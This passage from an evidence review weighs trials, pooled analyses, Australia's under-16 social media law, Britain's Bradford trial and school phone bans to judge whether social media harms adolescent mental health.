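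The broadest contrary evidence comes from Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski, who in 2023 compared Facebook's spread with wellbeing in 72 countries. They combined Facebook's own user figures with polls of nearly a million people between 2008 and 2019. People tended to report more life satisfaction and fewer negative experiences where Facebook had more users, and also within countries as Facebook grew. The links were small, and some were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

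This is evidence against a large harm to whole populations in every country, and it agrees with the Gallup comparison of young people described earlier. It is weaker evidence about cause than the college rollout, because colleges got Facebook according to their place in a queue, and nothing similar decided when a country took it up. As with the Gallup figures, rising incomes could hide some harm. Przybylski and Vuorre studied life satisfaction and everyday emotions, which may barely change when a small group becomes clinically depressed. The polls covered people aged 15 and over, so they would miss any harm confined to younger girls.

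## Experiments in which people give up social media

Natural experiments follow whole communities as a technology arrives. In other studies, researchers randomly choose some social media users and ask or pay them to stop. Random assignment deals with confounding and reverse causation, but the groups can still differ because of other effects of the request, such as the hope of feeling better.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

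In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of American users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. People who left spent less time online and more with family and friends, though they also watched more television alone. They reported greater wellbeing, held less polarised political views and knew less about the news. Many kept using Facebook less after the trial ended. Deactivation reduced feelings of depression by 0.09 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues later compared with their own estimate from Facebook's rollout to colleges.

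Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger team that included researchers at Meta repeated the exercise with many more participants. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), the team's paper on political attitudes, describes one trial with 19,857 Facebook users and another with 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on mood. In each trial, one group deactivated its accounts for six weeks and a comparison group did so for only the first week. Compared with the one-week break, the six-week break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Either improvement would be less than half a point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of seven points.

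The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The Instagram result fits Haidt's concern with young women, but Allcott and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. The design may also understate the benefit of a full break. Each trial removed one app and left people free to use others. The comparison group also gave up the app for a week, so any lasting benefit from that week would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

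In *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out*, Davis and Goldfield (2025) report more benefit from a much smaller trial. They recruited 220 people aged 17 to 25 who were already distressed and asked a random group to limit social media on their phones to one hour a day for three weeks, while the rest carried on as usual. The first group became less depressed and anxious, worried less about missing out and slept better. Both men and women benefited. Davis and Goldfield suspect that heavy use leaves many young people unharmed but hurts those already struggling.

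The results of these experiments depend heavily on what people do instead of using social media. Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, limited a random half of a group of students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, and tracked the students' digital activity over three quarters of an academic year. Those with the limit moved to instant messaging and spent as much time on their devices as before, and their wellbeing did not change significantly. In the 2018 trial, by contrast, leaving Facebook gave people more time for offline activities. When a trial finds no effect, the participants may only have swapped one screen activity for another.

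### The dispute over the pooled results

Most trials have a few hundred participants or fewer, so researchers combine their results. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of d = 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. In a passage quoted in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, he wrote that the average effects were "no different from zero" and that this undermined Haidt's and Twenge's claim that less time on social media would improve adolescents' mental health.

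An interval that includes zero does not show that the effect is zero. Ferguson's interval also includes 0.17, which is about as far from his estimate as zero is and close to the figures his opponents prefer. His data therefore fit their position about as well as his own.

Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson mixed very different studies, including some in which nobody cut their use of social media. Stein argues in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, a guest post on their newsletter, that the result would have been statistically significant without a series of errors. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues separated the same experiments by length of break. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 standard deviations, and longer ones made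 them feel better, by 0.156. These two averages combine to give Ferguson's 0.088 if the short breaks carry about a fifth of the weight. *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* explains that such a pooled figure averages many different true effects, some of which may be harmful and others helpful, so it need not describe any particular kind of break.

Haidt and Rausch attribute the early harm to withdrawal, since people who give up a habit often feel irritable for the first few days. That is plausible, but the trials were not randomly assigned to be short or long, so the two kinds may differ in other ways, such as whether they measured passing moods or symptoms of depression. Other pooled analyses have found mixed results on length. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found no consistent difference, but *Effect of Social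 Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint, found that longer breaks had larger effects on depression.

Haidt and Rausch rely most on the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which covers 32 articles and 5,544 people and found an average benefit of 0.17 across all outcomes. Haidt and Rausch quote higher figures for single outcomes, 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, but say in an endnote that these leave out studies that looked problematic. With every study included, the figures are 0.22 for depression and 0.17 for anxiety, so the benefit for anxiety depends heavily on which studies are included. Burnell and colleagues describe the pooled effects as small and see "only weak support" for restricting social media. Haidt and Rausch call the improvements consistent, and both descriptions fit the numbers.

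A third analysis, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), covered only depression and accounted for publication bias, the tendency of trials that find no effect to go unpublished. The table compares the pooled estimates with the results of the two election trials.

| Analysis | Studies | People | Benefit in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
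| Ferguson | 27 | – | 0.088, all outcomes |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's 27 | – | −0.175 for breaks under a week, 0.156 for longer ones |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles | 5,544 | 0.17, all outcomes |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 1,491 | 0.25, depression |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | 0.22, depression; 0.19, anxiety |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 election | 2 | 35,442 | 0.060, Facebook; 0.041, Instagram |

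The pooled analyses agree more than the dispute suggests, partly because they must share many of the same trials. They differ more from the election trials than from each other. Neither Burnell and colleagues nor the preprint can have included the election trials, which had several times as many participants as all the studies in either analysis combined. If everyone in the election trials and in Burnell and colleagues' analysis counted equally, the average benefit would be about 0.07. This figure is crude because leaving one app for five extra weeks is not the same as cutting down on all of them, but it is a reason to doubt that the true average for adults is as high as 0.2.

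### What participants expect

People who give up social media for an experiment know they have done so, and they have probably read that social media is bad for them. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* points out that most trials compare people who quit with people who carry on as usual, a comparison that may not account for participants giving the answers they think the researchers want.

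A small bias from participants' expectations would be enough to matter. The wellbeing questionnaire behind Haidt and Rausch's population estimate, the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, has 14 statements, each scored from 1 to 5. Suppose a break from social media has no effect, but each quitter scores one statement a point higher because she thinks she ought to feel better. The group's average total score would rise by one point, or 0.14 standard deviations, which is most of the benefit that Burnell and colleagues found.

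Meta gave a similar reason for dropping an experiment of its own, according to documents described by Haidt and Rausch that emerged in November 2025 in a lawsuit by American school districts. In 2020 the company and the media measurement firm Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury, in which a random group of users deactivated Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, these users reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with other people. Meta then called off further work, explaining internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had "tainted" the findings. One employee reportedly warned that withholding the findings would make Meta like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept it to themselves.

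Meta's objection is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every trial in the table. It was a good reason to run a second experiment with a better comparison group, but Meta stopped instead. Mercury adds little to the estimates, because the passage from Meta's summary gives no effect size and the plaintiffs had reason to quote the most damaging material. The documents are better evidence of how the company treated unwelcome results.

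Expectations would exaggerate the benefit, but other features of the trials could hide it. Every sample that Burnell and colleagues pooled was made up of college students or adults, with an average age of 23, and 70% of participants were women. Trials of adults cannot test Haidt and Rausch's claim that heavy use does lasting harm during puberty. Most of the breaks in the preprint lasted between one and three weeks, which Felton criticised as too short. On the other hand, an improvement in mood after three weeks might be gone after six months.

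Orben, a critic of the smartphone thesis, said in the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* that, to her knowledge, no high-quality study had substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s and examined the results. A 2026 review in *Frontiers in Developmental Psychology* found little direct evidence that social media bans improve teenagers' wellbeing, according to Courthouse News' *Teen social media bans spread despite limited evidence*.

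### Quitting alone

A person who quits by herself loses touch with friends who stay. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues measured this in a 2023 study of American college students, which Haidt and Rausch summarise. On average, students said they would need $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on campus gave up the app too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would pay for themselves and their classmates to leave together. Of the students, 58% said they would prefer a world without Instagram and 57% a world without TikTok.

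Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. Suppose a month on TikTok is worth $10 to a student when all her friends are there. If she alone leaves, she misses jokes and invitations, and the month is worth −$49. If everybody leaves, they meet more often and the month is worth $15. She would need to be paid $59 to leave alone, and would pay $5 for everyone to leave. Each student is better off staying as long as the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone left. In a trap, the price people demand for giving something up partly measures their fear of missing out, although economists usually take it as a measure of how much good the thing does them.

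People who quit alone can lose touch with friends, which is one source of the gap between the local and global effects that Felton described. If the relief of leaving raises well-being by 0.25 standard deviations and losing touch with friends lowers it by 0.10, the measured gain in a trial of lone quitters will be 0.15, while a whole school that quit together might gain the full 0.25 or more.

Bursztyn's results are good evidence of the gap in what students say they want. They are weaker evidence about mental health, because people often misjudge how a change will make them feel, and a student might pay to get rid of an app that wastes her time without depressing her. The averages also hide disagreement, since about four in ten students did not prefer a world without either app.

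### From an average effect to a national rise

Haidt and Rausch estimate that a broad reduction in social media use would cut depression by a third. They start from the benefit to wellbeing that Burnell and colleagues found, 0.22 standard deviations. The cut-off for probable depression is 1.43 standard deviations below the average score, and 7.7% of people fall below it. If everyone gained 0.22, the cut-off would be 1.65 below the new average and 5.0% would fall below it, a drop of 35%. Going from 5.0% back to 7.7% is a rise of 54%, which is why Haidt and Rausch also say that returning to normal use would raise depression by half.

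The result depends a good deal on the size of the average gain. If the gain is 0.17, as Burnell and colleagues found across all outcomes, the share below the cut-off falls to 5.5%, a 28% reduction. If it is 0.060, as in the Facebook election trial, the share falls only to 6.8%, an 11% reduction.

The estimate is even more sensitive to the assumption that everyone gains equally. Some people would gain several points and others would lose some, so the spread of scores would change as well as the average. If the average gain stays at 0.22 but the standard deviation grows from 7 to 7.5, 6.2% of people fall below the cut-off, and depression falls by about a fifth. If the standard deviation grows to just over 8, depression does not fall. But if people with low scores gain the most, as Davis and Goldfield's reasoning suggests, the scores bunch together. A standard deviation of 6.5 would leave 3.8%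 below the cut-off, half the original share. The trials' averages are not enough to determine which of these is closer to the truth.

Based on how common social media use is around the world, the preprint estimated that a short-term reduction could plausibly prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15.4% of cases of anxiety symptoms. The depression estimate is about half of Haidt and Rausch's, but would still be a large benefit for a public health measure.

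Haidt and Rausch also compare the benefit of a break with the harm of childhood maltreatment, which other researchers put at 0.22 for depression. The two numbers match, but the trials recorded questionnaire answers after a few weeks, whereas maltreatment raises the risk of a disorder for much of a person's life.

The same arithmetic can be run backwards to estimate how far average symptoms must have shifted to produce the national rise in depression. In the official American survey, 8.2% of adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2011 and 15.7% in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. If depressive symptoms follow a bell curve and everyone above a fixed line has an episode, that line was 1.39 standard deviations above the average in 2011 and 1.01 above it in 2019. The average adolescent would then have moved about 0.39 standard deviations towards depression, twice the 0.19 that Haidt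 and Rausch cite for depression.

| Assumed effect of social media | Adolescents with depression in 2019 | Share of the rise since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 for every adolescent | 15.7% | all |
| 0.19 for every adolescent | 11.5% | 44% |
| 0.19 for half of adolescents | 9.8% | 22% |
| 0.06 for every adolescent | 9.1% | 13% |

The third row accounts for the fact that not every teenager changed status. Smartphone ownership rose from 23% to 73% between 2011 and 2015, so about half of American teenagers got a smartphone in those years, and many of the rest were already using Facebook on a computer. The calculation fits Haidt's claim better over the period he concentrates on. The rise to 12.5% in 2015 requires a shift of only 0.24, which the trial results could nearly account for if they applied to everyone.

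Haidt and Rausch believe that the true effect is much larger than the trials suggest, because the trials don't measure the effects of puberty or of friends moving online together. They may be right, and an effect twice as large isn't absurd. But the argument that social media caused most of the rise then depends on the part of the effect that no trial has measured. The trials support a narrower claim, that social media could plausibly account for between a tenth and a half of the rise, if adolescents respond as adults do and expectations did not produce most of the benefit.

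### The British pilots and the Bradford trial

In 2026 British researchers began to study restrictions on teenagers, starting with the government's own pilots. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports on interviews that the research firm Savanta held with 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents before and after a month of restrictions in May. The first round had 309 interviews. One group of families limited each of six apps to 15 minutes a day, another blocked the apps from 9pm to 7am, a third removed them, and a fourth changed nothing.

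Many of the young people said they slept better, concentrated more and spent more time with their families. They also described being irritable in the first week, and some felt cut off from friends who made their plans on Snapchat. Families found ways around the rules, most often by using a tablet or an old phone. The 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance. The night-time block was the easiest to enforce, though many teenagers used the apps earlier or later in the day.

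The pilots can't show whether the restrictions caused any of this. Families volunteered, Savanta considered their preferences when assigning them to groups, and some switched to a different restriction when they could not keep to their own. Nobody checked what they reported against records of actual use, and the month included a school holiday with good weather. The most useful result concerns isolation. DSIT notes that the participants were restricting themselves while their classmates were not, and that limiting a whole school would be very different.

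The In Real Life (IRL) Trial in Bradford, in the north of England, limits social media use for whole groups. Dan Lewer, a public health doctor in the city, leads it with Orben. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), its entry in a public register of trials, the team planned to recruit pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools and to randomise entire year groups within each school, 30 to 36 in total. Pupils in the restricted year groups install an app that allows them one hour of social media a day and none between 9pm and 7am. The other pupils install the same app, but it only records their use. The restrictions last six weeks. The main outcome is anxiety, measured by a questionnaire at the start and the end, and the team will also measure depression and wellbeing. Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* also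 lists sleep, bullying, school absences and time with friends and family, as well as a separate analysis of pupils who were already anxious.

This design addresses several objections to the earlier trials. The participants are adolescents, most of them healthy, and because friends tend to be in the same year, a restricted pupil's friends will often be restricted too. The app records use, so the trial can measure how much the restriction actually reduces it. The trial doesn't restrict WhatsApp, because families rely on it. Pupils can therefore still arrange to meet, but they may also replace scrolling with messaging, as the students in Collis and Eggers's study did.

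Pupils will know which group they are in as soon as an app locks, and the outcomes come mainly from questionnaires, so expectations could still influence the result. Six weeks is too short to show the effect of years of use. Restricted pupils may also have friends in other years, at other schools, or in their own year but outside the trial. Contact between restricted and unrestricted pupils would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a limit on everyone.

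Randomising year groups also makes the trial less precise than its size suggests, because pupils in the same year resemble one another. If 4,000 pupils are spread over 32 year groups and 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, the trial is about as informative as one that randomised 1,150 pupils individually. The margin of error would then be about ±0.12 standard deviations, though adjusting for pupils' earlier scores should narrow it. With that margin, the trial could distinguish a benefit of 0.2 from no benefit, but not a benefit of 0.06. If it finds no significant effect, critics and supporters of the smartphone thesis could well disagree about what the result means, as they have about Ferguson's average.

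Arab48's *تجربة بريطانية تختبر أثر تقليل التواصل الاجتماعي في قلق المراهقين* (2026), an Arabic news report that draws on the BBC, says that 4,000 pupils had joined by the middle of October 2026, after a pilot with 200, and that the team had announced no results. The team hopes to finish its analysis by the middle of summer 2027. The British government plans to bar under-16s from social media by the spring, and Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) says researchers will study the policy's effects with two decades of data. According to the register, the trial can keep enrolling pupils until the end of March 2027. If the ban took effect while some of them were still in their six weeks, the comparison group would lose social media too.

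## Australia's age limit and school phone bans as tests on whole populations

A law that applies to every teenager in a country could help researchers estimate Felton's global effect, the effect of everybody quitting together, better than trials of lone volunteers can. It might also release teenagers from the collective trap that Bursztyn found among American students. The Bradford trial restricts whole year groups in one city, and a national age limit would do the same across a country.

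As with Facebook's rollout to colleges, this test works only if the first stage is strong, meaning that the age limit substantially reduces use. If teenagers keep using the apps as much as before, the limit won't change their mental health, even if the apps are seriously harming them. Finding no improvement would then be evidence about enforcement, not about the effects of social media.

### What the Australian law requires

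Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation report from the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists ten platforms the regulator considered covered when the law began: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies that failed to comply risked fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

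The law restricts accounts but not viewing, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. It also lets each company choose how to check ages. Both features make it more likely that the law will only slightly change how much children use social media.

The law's supporters wanted to reduce other harms as well as depression. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites a government-commissioned study of children aged 10 to 15, in which about 70% of those who used social media had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming. An age limit could reduce those harms without changing the national figures for depression.

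### A comparison at the sixteenth birthday

Barnes, Hall and colleagues published the first independent evaluation, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, in the *BMJ* in June 2026. They recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law began and surveyed 408 of them again about three months afterwards.

Researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A boy who turned 16 a month before the second survey could legally have an account, while a boy who would turn 16 a month after it could not, although the two are otherwise much alike. The researchers plot use against age in days, fit one line to those under 16 and another to those over, and measure the gap between the lines at the 16th birthday. If the lines put daily use at 60% just before the birthday and 85% just after, the law would have cut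 daily use by 25 percentage points among people of that age. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 16.

Barnes and colleagues detected no jump. They estimated the gap in daily use at five percentage points, with a confidence interval from −92 to +83. Since the gap can't be larger than 100 points in either direction, the interval includes almost every possible value. The second main outcome was the change in time spent per day, measured on a scale whose steps are roughly an hour. The estimate was about a third of a step, with an interval from 1.65 steps in one direction to 0.96 in the other.

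The intervals are so wide because the method uses only people close to the cut-off. For the analysis of daily social media use, an automated procedure chose an age range that included 49 adolescents under 16 and 38 over 16. Even simply comparing two groups of that size would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points if four-fifths of them used social media every day. Fitting a sloping line to each group makes the estimate much less precise.

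The team had planned for a larger effect and a larger usable sample. They assumed that 90% of adolescents on one side of the age cutoff would use social media daily and 45% on the other, citing British age checks on pornography sites, which cut access by 30 to 50%. With 450 participants, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Lowering daily use from 90% to 75% would be a considerable success for a public health measure, but this study would probably have missed it. Barnes and colleagues themselves call the study underpowered.

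There are also doubts about the cut-off, because other changes around age 16 could affect how much teenagers use social media. Sixteen is the age of consent in most Australian states and the age at which teenagers can get a learner's driving permit, and some leave school around then. The team also found that families' socioeconomic status differed on the two sides of the cut-off, which should not happen if the groups are alike.

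Regression discontinuity has a further drawback here, which even a sample of many thousands would not fix. Adolescents just under and just over 16 are often classmates and friends. If the law removes 15-year-olds from Snapchat, their 16-year-old friends will find less to do there too. A national law was worth studying because of this spillover, but comparing the two groups subtracts it. The design would therefore come closer to measuring the local effect than the global one.

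The simple before-and-after figures in the same study are more suggestive:

| Age at follow-up | Any social media every day | A restricted platform every day |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% to 49% | 60% to 52% |
| 14–15 | 78% to 69% | 77% to 65% |
| 16 and over | 80% to 89% | 89% to 85% |

A difference-in-differences calculation on the first column puts the law's effect on 14- and 15-year-olds at about 17 points, and the same calculation on the second column gives about eight. The law should have a larger effect on the platforms it restricts, so the 17 is probably due in large part to chance or to how teenagers understood the two questions. Only about 100 participants were 16 or over. An eight-point effect is plausible, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

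The study does show that the law had not kept most participants under 16 off the restricted platforms. More than 85% had used at least one in the previous week, most of them through their own accounts. Two-thirds of the users had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age. Among 12- and 13-year-old users, 29% had used somebody else's account. Only 2 to 3% of users had used software that hides their location.

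Commentators disagree about what these results show. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence*, concluded that "a simple ban is ineffective". AVPA's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that nobody has properly tested the law, because platforms barely applied the checks. AVPA represents companies that sell age checks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is the better reading of the data. The public health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba, who does not have that commercial interest, made the same point, writing that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" (quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*).

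### The regulator's evaluation

The eSafety Commissioner is running a larger study with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, which helped design it and advises on the analysis. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* describes it as a two-year evaluation with an independent academic advisory group. The regulator surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, in November and December 2025. It surveyed a subset again in March and April 2026, and the published results cover the 803 children in that subset who were still under 16.

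The share of these children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of this difference comes from YouTube, which children can watch without an account and which nearly three-quarters of them still watched. But the same pattern appears on TikTok, where the share with an account fell from 28.2% to 21.7% and the share using TikTok went from 35.8% to 34.6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

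The regulator also tracked individual children across both surveys. Of every 100, 37 had an account both times, 13 lost or gave up all their accounts, and five gained one. Of the 13, ten kept using the platforms without an account and three stopped using them.

Children who still had accounts mostly hadn't needed to get around an age check. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said the platform's check had got their age wrong. Company totals make the ban look more effective. According to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026), an article in a church magazine, the regulator reported that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts within days. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, another research team's plan, estimates that deactivation would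 affect about 1.19 million young people, or about four accounts each. A teenager who loses one of several accounts may lose very little, so the number of accounts removed is a poor measure of the first stage.

The regulator found no change in children's wellbeing, self-esteem, psychological distress or sleep quality. This is weak evidence against the smartphone thesis, because the share of children using the platforms fell by only 4.4 points. A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose that giving up the platforms improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, about the benefit in the pooled trials. The average across all 803 children would then rise by 0.009 standard deviations. If children's scores in the two surveys correlated at 0.5, the margin of error on the average change would be about ±0.07, eight times as large as that rise. Dividing the margin by 4.4% gives the range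 for each child who stopped, so the result would be compatible with any effect from a gain of 1.6 standard deviations to an equally large loss.

The regulator says it isn't yet possible to judge whether the policy can achieve its aims. Its study has no comparison group. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and use normally rises with age, so the true reduction may be somewhat larger than the measured one. But children who know they aren't supposed to have an account may be less willing to report one. The surveys also took place at different times of year. Children reported doing more homework in the second, which the regulator thinks may be because the first ran into the summer holidays.

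The share of children who believed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Children's beliefs about their peers therefore seem to have changed more than their behaviour. If the collective trap works as Bursztyn describes, this change in beliefs could make it easier for some children to leave social media later. However, publicity about the law could have changed their answers without affecting what they do.

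Other changes complicate any future test. The share of children who used messaging services daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and children played online games more often. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If parents can't help with problems they don't know about, the law could do some harm, and a mental health survey would measure only the net result.

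### What later surveys could show

Evidence from after the first three months is thin. In June 2026 AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile. Six months into the law, 78% of under-16s in the survey were still using social media, and only 31% had ever had their face scanned to estimate their age. The regulator ran its own six-month survey in June and July, and another was due in November and December. Barnes and colleagues planned a 12-month follow-up for December. News reports at the end of 2026 still relied on the three-month results. Luke Wolfenden, one of the *BMJ* researchers, cited them in an interview with Korean television in late November (정 and 신, 2026, *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*). In December, Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) quoted the policy researcher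 Louise Holly as saying that it was unrealistic to expect an immediate turnaround.

The first stage, meaning the age limit's effect on social media use, may grow. A law that took effect in September lets the regulator demand more information from companies and doubles the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026). If companies closed most of the remaining underage accounts within a few weeks, researchers would have a much sharper change to study than the one in December 2025.

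The regulator's evaluation will continue to measure distress, wellbeing, self-esteem and sleep. It will also use records of smartphone activity and administrative data, so it should rely less on what children say about themselves. The regulator may compare children who keep their accounts with those who lose them, but this would reintroduce confounding, since children with watchful parents are probably more likely to lose an account and may be happier for other reasons. Even face-scanning errors would not sort children at random, because a 13-year-old girl who looks 16 has probably gone through puberty early, which may affect her mood regardless of what she does online.

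Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, describe a separate study that surveys young adolescents four times about their mental health, wellbeing and cognition. They call the law a chance for a "quasi-experimental investigation". The strength of that test depends on the comparison used, because distress among young Australians was already easing before the law took effect. Comparing Australia's trend with trends in similar countries would help, but only while those countries have no age limits of their own.

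A second reform will soon overlap with the first. In November 2026 Parliament passed a "digital duty of care", which makes platforms responsible for users' safety and takes effect in a year, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The regulator's 24-month survey is due in November and December 2027, so if distress has fallen by then, researchers will find it hard to tell which law caused the drop.

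A more basic difficulty is that the law's full effects may not be evident for a decade, according to Barnes and colleagues. They suspect it will do most for children under eight, who can be kept from starting to use social media, and least for teenagers who already use it. Haidt's claim about puberty concerns the younger children, so the best test of it can't produce results until the 2030s, when the apps may be quite different.

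### School phone bans

School phone bans also apply to whole groups of friends, and because schools adopt them at different times, researchers can compare schools that have a ban with schools that don't yet. However, a ban covers only part of the day, so how much it reduces pupils' total phone use depends on what they do after school.

The best English evidence comes from the SMART Schools study. Goodyear and colleagues (2025), in *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use*, surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 schools, of which 20 barred recreational phone use and 10 allowed it. During school hours, pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones and about 30 minutes less on social media. Their use across the whole weekday and at weekends was not detectably different. They may have made up the time in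 the evening, or the reduction may have been too small to detect among so many hours of use. The bans did not clearly reduce total use, which is what most theories about sleep and social comparison concern.

Classroom learning is a fairer test of these bans, because a phone can distract a pupil from a lesson only while it is in the room. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) compared 91 English schools before and after they banned phones, and found that test scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among the weakest pupils. *The impact of banning mobile phones in Swedish secondary schools* (Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors, 2020) repeated the comparison and found no improvement.

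A 2023 Florida law restricted phones in lessons. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) compared schools in one large Florida district where students had used their phones heavily with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose at first, especially among Black students, and test scores improved modestly in the second year, so a one-year study would have found mostly the rise in suspensions. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain much of the gain in scores.

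The largest randomised trial, Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen's *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (2025), followed nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges and universities in India. Grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations among students who had to hand in their phones before class, and weaker students gained more. The result is close to the English one from nine years earlier, and random assignment rules out the explanation that better-run institutions adopted bans first. Bans probably improve learning slightly, at least where teachers enforce them, though the Swedish result suggests that this isn't guaranteed.

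The evidence on wellbeing is less consistent. In SMART Schools, pupils at schools with stricter phone rules scored 0.48 points lower on the Warwick–Edinburgh wellbeing scale, with a confidence interval from 2.05 points lower to 1.06 higher. The scale's standard deviation is about seven points, so a benefit above 0.15 standard deviations looks unlikely. But the study compared schools at one point in time, and schools with more troubled pupils may have restricted phones sooner, which would hide a benefit.

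*Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) followed Norwegian middle schools that banned smartphones at different times, before and after each ban. Girls' visits to specialists for psychological problems fell by almost 60%, and their grades rose by about 0.08 standard deviations. Bullying fell among both sexes, but boys' mental health and grades did not change significantly.

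The fall in girls' visits is hard to accept at face value. Haidt and Rausch expect a broad cut in social media use, at all hours, to lower depression by about a third, and a school ban removes phones for only part of the day. The two figures may not conflict outright, because visits can fall further than the number of depressed girls if a few patients account for many of the visits. Schools also chose when to act, so a head teacher worried about bullying might have banned phones and tightened supervision in the same term. Still, a school ban could plausibly reduce bullying without changing how long pupils spend online in the evening, and all pupils at the school would share that benefit.

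In the Indian trial, by contrast, students' wellbeing and overall digital use did not change significantly, and they reported slightly more fear of missing out. These students were older than the Norwegian girls and gave up their phones only during class, so the trial can't show whether a stricter ban would help 13-year-olds.

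## How expert panels, courts and governments decided on disputed evidence

Parents and politicians wanted advice about social media long before anyone could run a trial on whole year groups. Three American bodies gave advice in reports published in 2023 and 2024, and they disagreed. The American Psychological Association said social media was neither inherently beneficial nor inherently harmful to young people. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which Congress chartered to advise the government, cautioned against measures aimed at the whole population. The Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health, called for urgent action, including stronger age limits.

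### Three reports on the same subject

In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared the research each report cited, and how each report used it, to find out why the reports disagreed.

| Report | Length | Journal articles cited | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA (two advisories) | 6 and 11 pages | 77 | Neither good nor harmful in itself; platforms should change risky features |
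| National Academies | 287 pages | 527 | Evidence does not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population |
| Surgeon General | 25 pages | 64 | Evidence does not show that social media is safe enough for young people |

Between them the reports cited 617 different journal articles, and only four of these, under 1%, appeared in all three. The percentage is low partly because the Surgeon General cited only 64 articles. Even if the other two bodies had cited all of them, the shared articles would have made up at most about 12% of the total. But four out of a possible 64 is still very few for expert groups working on the same subject at about the same time.

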